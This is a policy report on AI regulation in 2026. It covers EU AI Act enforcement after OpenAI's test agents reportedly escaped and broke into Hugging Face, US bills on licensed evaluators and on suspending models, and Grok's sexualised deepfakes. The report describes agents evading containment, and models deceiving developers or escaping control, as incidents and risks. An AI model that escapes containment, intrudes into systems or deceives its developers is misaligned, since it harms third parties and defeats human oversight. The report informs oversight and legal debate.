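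These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

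The investigative powers matter as much as the fines. The AI Office can demand documents and information, and the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and can appoint independent experts to do so. METR discloses that the AI Office already pays it for advice, which provides a small part of its income. In principle, an evaluator like METR could return to OpenAI with legal authority and ask the questions that OpenAI excluded in July.

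### The Commission's requests

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these documents insufficient and used its new powers to send formal requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14.

That day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed in Dublin that the AI Office had sent such requests, without naming the companies. She had told the Act's scientific panel five days earlier that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A request is not an accusation,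 as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* notes, and the public doesn't see the answers.

The questions about external evaluation could have a lasting effect. OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily in July. If the Commission came to treat outside evaluation as a normal part of managing systemic risk, a developer that refused it would have to explain why.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that proceedings could open that month or slip to January, and that officials had wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Neither company commented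 immediately.

Nearly five months had passed since the attack. The Commission had taken more than two of those months, from early August to mid-October at the latest, to move from voluntary documents to formal questions. METR had published 91 pages by the end of August. It could work quickly because OpenAI gave it access, whereas the Commission needs a record that will survive a challenge in court.

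### Does the Act cover a model nobody had released?

The Commission will have to deal with the Act's research exemptions before it can fine anyone. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they go on the market, and separately excludes models that exist solely for scientific research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

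Lawyers who doubt the Commission's authority point out that both companies were testing. OpenAI's case looks especially strong for the internal model that supplied most of the agents. OpenAI describes it as a research prototype that it never intended to release, and only a few of its staff used it. The exemption also has a policy rationale. The test that went wrong was meant to find out how dangerous the models were, and a developer that risks a fine whenever such a test goes badly may run fewer of them.

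People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's text gives this view some support. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that come from a model's "development", an odd word to choose if the duty began only at release. The preamble adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But the same paragraph repeats that the definition does not cover models in research before they reach the market, so both sides can cite it.

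The Commission has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI sells that model to the public and copies of it took part in the break-in. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and count the developer's later versions as the same model. That weighs against any argument by OpenAI that the test versions were a different model because they ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Under the guidelines, the internal prototype might also belong to a model already on the market, if it grew out of the same training run as a product. OpenAI says only that the two models were of comparable scale. Bot Mutiny describes the model in Anthropic's three incidents only as a recent one. If Anthropic was already selling it, the exemption would be harder to use.

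The Commission's weakest argument is probably that the break-in counted as testing "in real world conditions", which Article 2's exclusion for testing does not cover. The agents did reach the real world when they broke into another company's servers, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. That definition fits a planned pilot much better than an escape.

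Timing may also be a problem for the Commission. Hugging Face cut off the agents 20 days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The duties were already binding, but OpenAI could object to a fine for what it did in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure continued into August, such as a company still lacking an adequate plan for containing its agents, or if it found fault with the replies to its own requests.

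Before the escapes, researchers had complained that the AI Act's research exemptions were too narrow. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that in many cases the exemptions don't fit how machine-learning researchers work, and suggests changes to reduce the Act's burden on them. Legislators had in mind a laboratory whose experiments stay inside until someone decides to sell the result. A university group that trains a small model and a company that runs thousands of agents with hacking skills both count as doing research, though only the company's agents are likely to get into another firm's servers.

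If the companies' reading prevails, a developer would have to give the AI Office a risk assessment for the model it sells but not for a more persistent one it keeps for its own experiments. METR had warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before anyone releases them. The Commission could try to close the gap with new guidelines, but they can't override Article 2. The EU's courts have the final say on what the article means, and only the EU's legislators can change it.

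## California's disclosure law and the federal bills for independent audits

METR could study OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 only because both companies let it in. Lawmakers who don't want outside checks to depend on a company's permission can require developers to publish facts about their safety work, so that anyone can compare promises with conduct. They can also require developers to admit evaluators. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, takes the first approach. In Congress, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026 would require outside audits as well, and so would a rival draft from Anthropic that became public in October.

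### What California makes developers publish

*California SB 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it uses, how it protects the model from theft, and who inside the company is responsible for this work. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack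 or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 lets each company choose its own risk thresholds and safeguards and sets no limit on acceptable risk. A company can weaken them later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must keep the promises they make, but the law requires them to promise very little. It may even encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since they are less likely to break these than precise ones.

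When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to use any. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. Developers' reports are confidential, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without physically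 injuring anyone, so SB 53 would have required a report only if they had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, and only California's attorney general can sue for it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 in most respects. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts both laws, Illinois's SB 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

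### The complaint against OpenAI

An early test of SB 53 came within six weeks. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it rated a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's own framework requires special safeguards to keep models with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, The Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking the framework because the company did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release. If the group was right, OpenAI had also broken California law, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

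OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report it had published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and OpenAI believed this model lacked that ability.

The Midas Project could make its accusation because the framework and the safety report were both public. Settling it would require evidence of how independently the model could work, and OpenAI held most of that evidence. The reply also shows a weakness in holding companies to their own commitments. OpenAI clarified its rule in the same document that announced the release, so nobody outside the company could object to its interpretation beforehand.

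As far as is publicly known, the attorney general has not brought a case over the complaint. Prosecutors may lack the evidence or staff to bring one, or may still be investigating, so the absence of a case does not clear OpenAI. The Midas Project cannot sue in the attorney general's place.

### Insiders who report, and insiders who resign

Employees know things that published frameworks leave out. SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the inquiry.

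These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but not reports of dangers that break no law. SB 53 does not protect either group for talking to a journalist.

The best-known insiders of 2026 went public anyway. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.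 By then Anthropic's own chief executive had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

Giving up a well-paid job makes a warning more credible, but a claim that a company is reckless is still hard to check without the records the person left there. The resignations did more to motivate legislators than to inform them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, cites employees' warnings and a summer of incidents involving rogue AI as reasons Congress was more willing to regulate in October than in July.

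### Models below the threshold

Most of SB 53's duties depend on the term "frontier model", which the law defines by the amount of computing used in training. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high.

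The statute counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. If it uses 7 × 10^25 operations on a base model and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model, although neither stage alone would have made it one. But the definition does not mention failed experiments, or the computing that another model uses to produce training data. If Kaplan's figures leave out some later stage of training, a few of the models may be above the threshold.

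If the figures cover everything the statute counts, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer, because the law covers any company that has trained or begun to train at least one model above the compute threshold, and the word "most" suggests that Anthropic has. It would still need a framework, but the framework, release reports and incident reports would have to cover only its frontier models. Anthropic could therefore release its most capable model without a legal duty to publish a risk assessment, if it trained that model without exceeding the threshold.

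Anthropic publishes such assessments anyway, so the public loses little for now. The gap would matter more with a company that disclosed only what the law required. A developer whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no obligations under SB 53, however capable the models were and however much money it made.

The gap will grow as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations to train in 2025 would take 10^26 in 2027. The law would not cover the 2027 model, because it applies only to models that use more than 10^26 operations. California's Department of Technology has to review the definition every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it as posing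 systemic risk.

Computing power has one advantage as a threshold, which is that a developer can calculate it before release, whereas a threshold based on ability needs a test that people trust. It works as a first filter, but SB 53 uses it as the only filter.

### Licensed verifiers in the House bill

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call (2026). On July 23 they and four colleagues introduced its frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

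The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes its publication duties largely from SB 53 and adds two kinds of outside check. The first applies to developers that, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. Such an auditor could have examined the tests behind OpenAI's answer to The Midas Project in February 2026.

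The second check is for "very large" developers, which earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Each would also have to retain an independent verification organisation to judge the framework's quality. The organisation would report at least every six months, covering models the company used only internally as well as those it sold.

The verifier would have a right of access to unredacted records and to the developer's systems and staff. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether the response was adequate. The public version could still have redactions, but officials could read the full text on request and decide whether a redaction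 went too far. If METR had written its November assessment under these rules, officials could have read what Anthropic removed from it.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to explain its methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The independence requirement could need interpretation for an evaluator such as METR, which accepts free use of developers' models. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had found the fault and the developer had ignored its advice.

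This arrangement resembles what Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call a regulatory market. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they argued that governments lack the knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and cannot update them fast enough. They proposed that governments instead set the outcomes they want, license private regulators that can achieve them, and require developers to buy the services of one. The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Developers could also favour the most lenient regulators, so the system depends on whether the government checks results and withdraws licences.

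Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, says the bill's version of the idea comes from its own work. In the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom dates the model back a decade and argues that officials now depend almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because Congress would not have to write technical standards into law that would then go out of date.

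Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the expected benefits of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. A verifier would therefore have to estimate how much a model benefits the world, which security testers do not usually do. A very useful model could also pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one. Two competent verifiers could disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk even if their tests gave identical results.

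The developer would choose its own licensed verifier. The bill forbids paying the yearly auditor according to results, and leaves the verifiers' conflicts of interest to future regulations. It lets the Under Secretary order a fresh assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding, but does not adopt the random assignment or central payment that worked in Gujarat.

Patients with PIP implants could sue the certifier for carelessness, but the FRONTIER Act would not let victims of a catastrophe caused by a model sue a licensed verifier on that ground. They could sue only for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. This immunity might persuade more firms to enter a field where a single mistake could bankrupt them, but it would leave the threat of losing their licences as the main penalty for careless work.

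The audit requirement could take some time to start, and it would never start if no verifier qualified. The licensing rules would be due 180 days after the bill became law, and very large developers would have up to a year to comply after the first suitable verifier got its licence.

### The draft from Anthropic

Politico reported on October 16 that Anthropic had been confidentially showing members of Congress a different bill. The 37-page draft does not name the company (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), and its findings section is blank. But an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and described it as a version of proposals the company had been making since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

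| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Who approves evaluators | The Commerce Department licenses them | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who chooses and pays them | The developer | The developer, if payment doesn't depend on the results |
| How often they report | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
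| Deadline for warning of imminent danger | 72 hours after the evaluator reaches that conclusion | 72 hours after the evaluator completes the assessment |
| Who can suspend a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| First suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |

Anthropic's draft has a lower threshold, 10^25, and would probably cover many of the Claude models that Kaplan described. The FRONTIER Act would exclude them, and regulators could not easily change this because they may raise its threshold but not lower it. Hashim, a critic of Anthropic's draft, says it has good provisions on security inside AI companies, failures to contain a model, and the risks of automated AI research.

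The rules for evaluators are much weaker. In a comment quoted by Hashim, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". That is the obvious danger in a regulatory market without a licensing authority. The draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators, so officials who saw this happening could not correct it without a new law. The position of Clark's company on oversight of evaluators, the most important issue, was quite different from the one in his theory.

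The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set deadlines for warnings that look alike but start at different moments. Suppose an evaluator discovers in the second week of a three-month assessment that a model can escape its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act would require a warning within 72 hours of that discovery if the evaluator judged the danger imminent, while Anthropic's draft would let the evaluator wait until the assessment ended.

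### Who may stop a model

The harshest criticism of Anthropic's draft concerned its process for stopping a dangerous model. Commerce would have to persuade a judge with a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, said this made him "viscerally angry" and noted that the draft did not require judges to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

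The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's sale, development or use inside the company without going to a judge, based on a preliminary view that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent. The developer could then ask for a hearing, which the Secretary would have to hold and decide within 30 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

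That is a lot of power for one politician to hold. Courts could review the first order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A Secretary with a grudge could therefore keep a company's main product off the market for up to 45 days on thin evidence. Hashim attributes Anthropic's draft partly to the company's experience with what he calls a capricious executive branch, and the fear of such abuse has some basis. The FRONTIER Act would give developers some protection by forbidding any other official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, though officials could still restrict it on other grounds.

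Congress could compromise by letting Commerce act at once and requiring it to justify the order to a judge within days, but neither text does this.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to the criticism the weekend after the leak, and the company promised to revise the text, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Cimino's statement that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz accepted that a draft bill is a compromise but thought this one was a bad starting point, because other people would make further compromises from it.

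On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include auditing and evaluators who work inside the companies, which goes beyond a visit every 180 days.

### What the states would lose

Both texts would bar states from requiring frontier developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, submit to audits or report incidents. According to Hashim, that would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Cimino conceded that the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough".

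The draft is in tension with other positions Anthropic has taken. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company argued in June that Congress should override state law only if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that it also broke with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts bill that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic's federal draft would have overridden that bill too.

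Companies have a fair argument for a single national law. Fifty sets of audits would take up much of the few qualified auditors' time and could produce fifty slightly different reports on the same model. However, states have passed laws while Congress has not. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the June discussion draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless its clause on state law changed. That clause would have expired after three years. The July bill's version covers a narrower range of state laws but has no expiry date.

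The campaign group Public Citizen called the June draft "disastrous", Gizmodo reported, because it would take tools away from the states while doing nothing about discrimination, fraud or harm to young people. The July text addresses part of this criticism by letting states continue to protect children, enforce consumer and civil rights law, and regulate the organisations that use AI. State attorneys general could also sue developers under the federal law for up to $1 million per violation per day, unless the federal government sued first. Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53. A breach that lasted 30 days could cost a developer up to $30 million under the House bill, while SB 53's penalties are not multiplied by the number of days.

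Unless its sponsors change it, the bill could leave Californians without an enforceable safety framework for several months. Its clause on state law has no start date, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill passed, while developers would have a year to publish the federal framework and arrange their first audit. The federal system for reporting incidents could take 180 days to set up. The clause bars states from enforcing "new" obligations, which a court might read as sparing laws already in force, but the sponsors say they want a uniform national standard.

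The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) included a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation, but the July bill does not. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive the July bill, because they cover what employees may report, while the bill overrides rules about what developers must disclose. Employees in states without such a law would gain no protection from it.

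### The position in Congress

OpenAI supports the House bill. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it called for California's law to go further. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the change could help prevent a catastrophe but might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. The concern about competitors is more plausible for fixed costs such as a yearly audit, which burden small firms more, although the House bill reserves its most expensive duties for the largest developers. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that others in the industry objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its requirements to share data.

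Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing AI systems during testing (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act's page on LegiScan, a legislative tracker, lists no step after the bill's referral to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*).

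Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and if it has not passed the bills by then, their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

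## Grok's sexualised images and the bans that followed

While Congress was still considering its bills on frontier models, a narrower European Union law took effect on December 2, 2026. It banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Eleven months earlier, users of the social network X had made huge numbers of such images with Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Journalists, victims and campaigners raised the alarm within days, and X restricted the tool before any investigating regulator had reached a finding.

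### How X responded

On December 29, 2025, X launched a feature that let users alter photos of real people by typing a request. A news story carried by LexisNexis gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as examples. Grok posted the results publicly on X, where anyone could see them, including the people pictured.

X first put the responsibility on its users. At the start of January, its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On January 7, Jaruszewski's *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026) reported that Grok was still producing sexualised pictures of famous women and of minors. X limited image generation to paying users on January 9, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around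 three million sexualised images this month according to research*. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

*Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, notes that these restrictions came only after widespread harm and public outcry. But X was also under official pressure. Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026) reports that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted the company on January 5 and set a deadline of January 9. The first restriction came on the day of the deadline, and the second two days after Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Outsiders can't tell how much X was responding to embarrassment and how much to the prospect of a fine.

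The restrictions only partly worked. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Reuters found Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when users told it the subject had not consented. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Instructions for getting round the restrictions were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

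### Counting the images

The most quoted figure, three million sexualised images in 11 days, is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made on X between December 29 and January 8, and used AI to help sort them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3,003,000. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,300, or one every 41 seconds.

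With a sample this large, the sampling error in the 65% figure is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is based on far fewer pictures, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

There is more doubt about what the group counted. A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner, for *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, that people had reviewed the sample by hand. But Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that the group did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the three million may show invented people, or users who uploaded pictures of themselves, so the OECD entry goes beyond the evidence in calling all of them non-consensual.

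The New York Times (2026) separately analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7. It used one AI model to pick out those containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and had people check a selection. The Decoder gives the newspaper's estimate as at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. That is about 200,000 a day, compared with 273,000 a day in CCDH's count, which also included men and children. Both teams used AI to sort the pictures, so they could have made similar mistakes, but their counts would have to be far too high for the problem to be minor.

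Both counts were possible only because Grok posted the images publicly. Neither includes images that people made privately in Grok's separate app or on its website.

CCDH also found that 29 of the 101 images of children were still up on X on January 15. Even after X deleted a post, anyone with the direct link could still open the image, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

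### The investigations

LexisNexis reports that several countries had banned Grok by January 22, less than four weeks after the launch. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) names Malaysia and Indonesia among the countries that took regulatory action. A national ban works quickly, but it also stops people who were using the chatbot lawfully.

British and European authorities took the slower course of investigating and making law.

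| Who acted | Legal basis | Step and date | Days after launch | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Opens investigation of X, January 12 | 14 | Open, with no finding announced |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opens investigation of X, January 26 | 28 | Undecided |
| United Kingdom | Criminal law | Makes it an offence to create or request such images, February 6 | 39 | In force |
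| European Union | AI Act, as amended | Ban on the AI systems begins, December 2 | 338 | In force |

Britain's Online Safety Act requires a platform to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. These duties had applied since March 2025, so Ofcom did not need a new law to investigate X. The regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

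But the Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through a search. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, where only the person typing sees the result. The Act could still cover the same picture if it appeared on X. The Information Commissioner's Office opened an inquiry into X and xAI under data protection law on the same day.

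In October Ofcom narrowed its case to focus on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says investigators had discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving that the user was an adult. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set aside the duties specific to children without making findings on them. The fault had little to do with the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. Before Ofcom can fine X over Grok, it has to issue a provisional notice and consider the company's reply.

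Ofcom argues that a fair process takes months and makes its decisions "stick". Griffiths (2026), who heads Ofcom's online safety work, explained in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, that the regulator can ask a court to block a site or cut off its payments only while the site is still breaching its duties. A company that withdraws a feature after two weeks may therefore avoid a block, though it can still be fined. Griffiths suggested that Parliament could let Ofcom order companies to take interim action in urgent cases.

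The European Commission's case depends on what X did before launching Grok's functions. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a special risk assessment beforehand (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

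*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examines the three annual risk reports that X had produced. None assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that X should have included Grok, because it was either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission has not yet ruled on that. Vergnolle also describes intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators to scale back their enforcement of the Act.

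### The European ban

Legislators added the ban to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 law that also postponed the Act's high-risk duties. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped steer the bill through, led the effort, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The Commission had proposed the omnibus before the scandal, so supporters of a ban could add it to a bill already in progress. Even so, the ban became law almost seven months after the Grok feature appeared and did not apply for another four months.

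*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the two new prohibitions. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. It is illegal to sell either kind of system, put it into service or use it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

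The EU ban on AI nudification apps allows a general image generator to stay on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Unlike Britain's Online Safety Act, the ban also covers pictures that a user never shares.

The ban may not cover everything Grok produced in January. A bikini covers the body parts named in the first prohibition, so a "put her in a bikini" edit of an adult could fall outside its literal wording. X's own rule against revealing clothing is broader here. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, so companies have had to start complying before they know its final interpretation.

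National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go straight to court. When the ban began, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Many users find these tools through app stores and search engines, whose operators are much easier for regulators to reach than those of anonymous websites.

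On the afternoon of the ban's first day, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Only one, a site under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. A single day is too short to judge enforcement, but authorities had known the date since July. Fines may not help much against the rest. According to Griffiths's letter, money is particularly hard to collect from overseas sites with no assets in the country, and EU authorities will face the same difficulty.

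### A test that would have taken minutes

No law required an independent evaluator to test the image feature before X released it. The Digital Services Act required X to assess the risks itself. British law also relied on the company's own assessment, and Ofcom is checking whether X updated it before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The Digital Services Act does make very large platforms pay for an independent audit every year, but a new feature can easily cause harm before the next audit.

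A competent tester would almost certainly have found the problem. Nudification apps already existed, so the obvious first test was to upload a photo of a clothed woman and ask Grok to undress her. Even random requests would have exposed the problem. If 65% of requests lead to a sexualised picture, as in CCDH's sample, the chance that ten random requests produce none is about 1 in 36,000. Nobody knew that percentage before the launch, but it shows that very little testing was needed.

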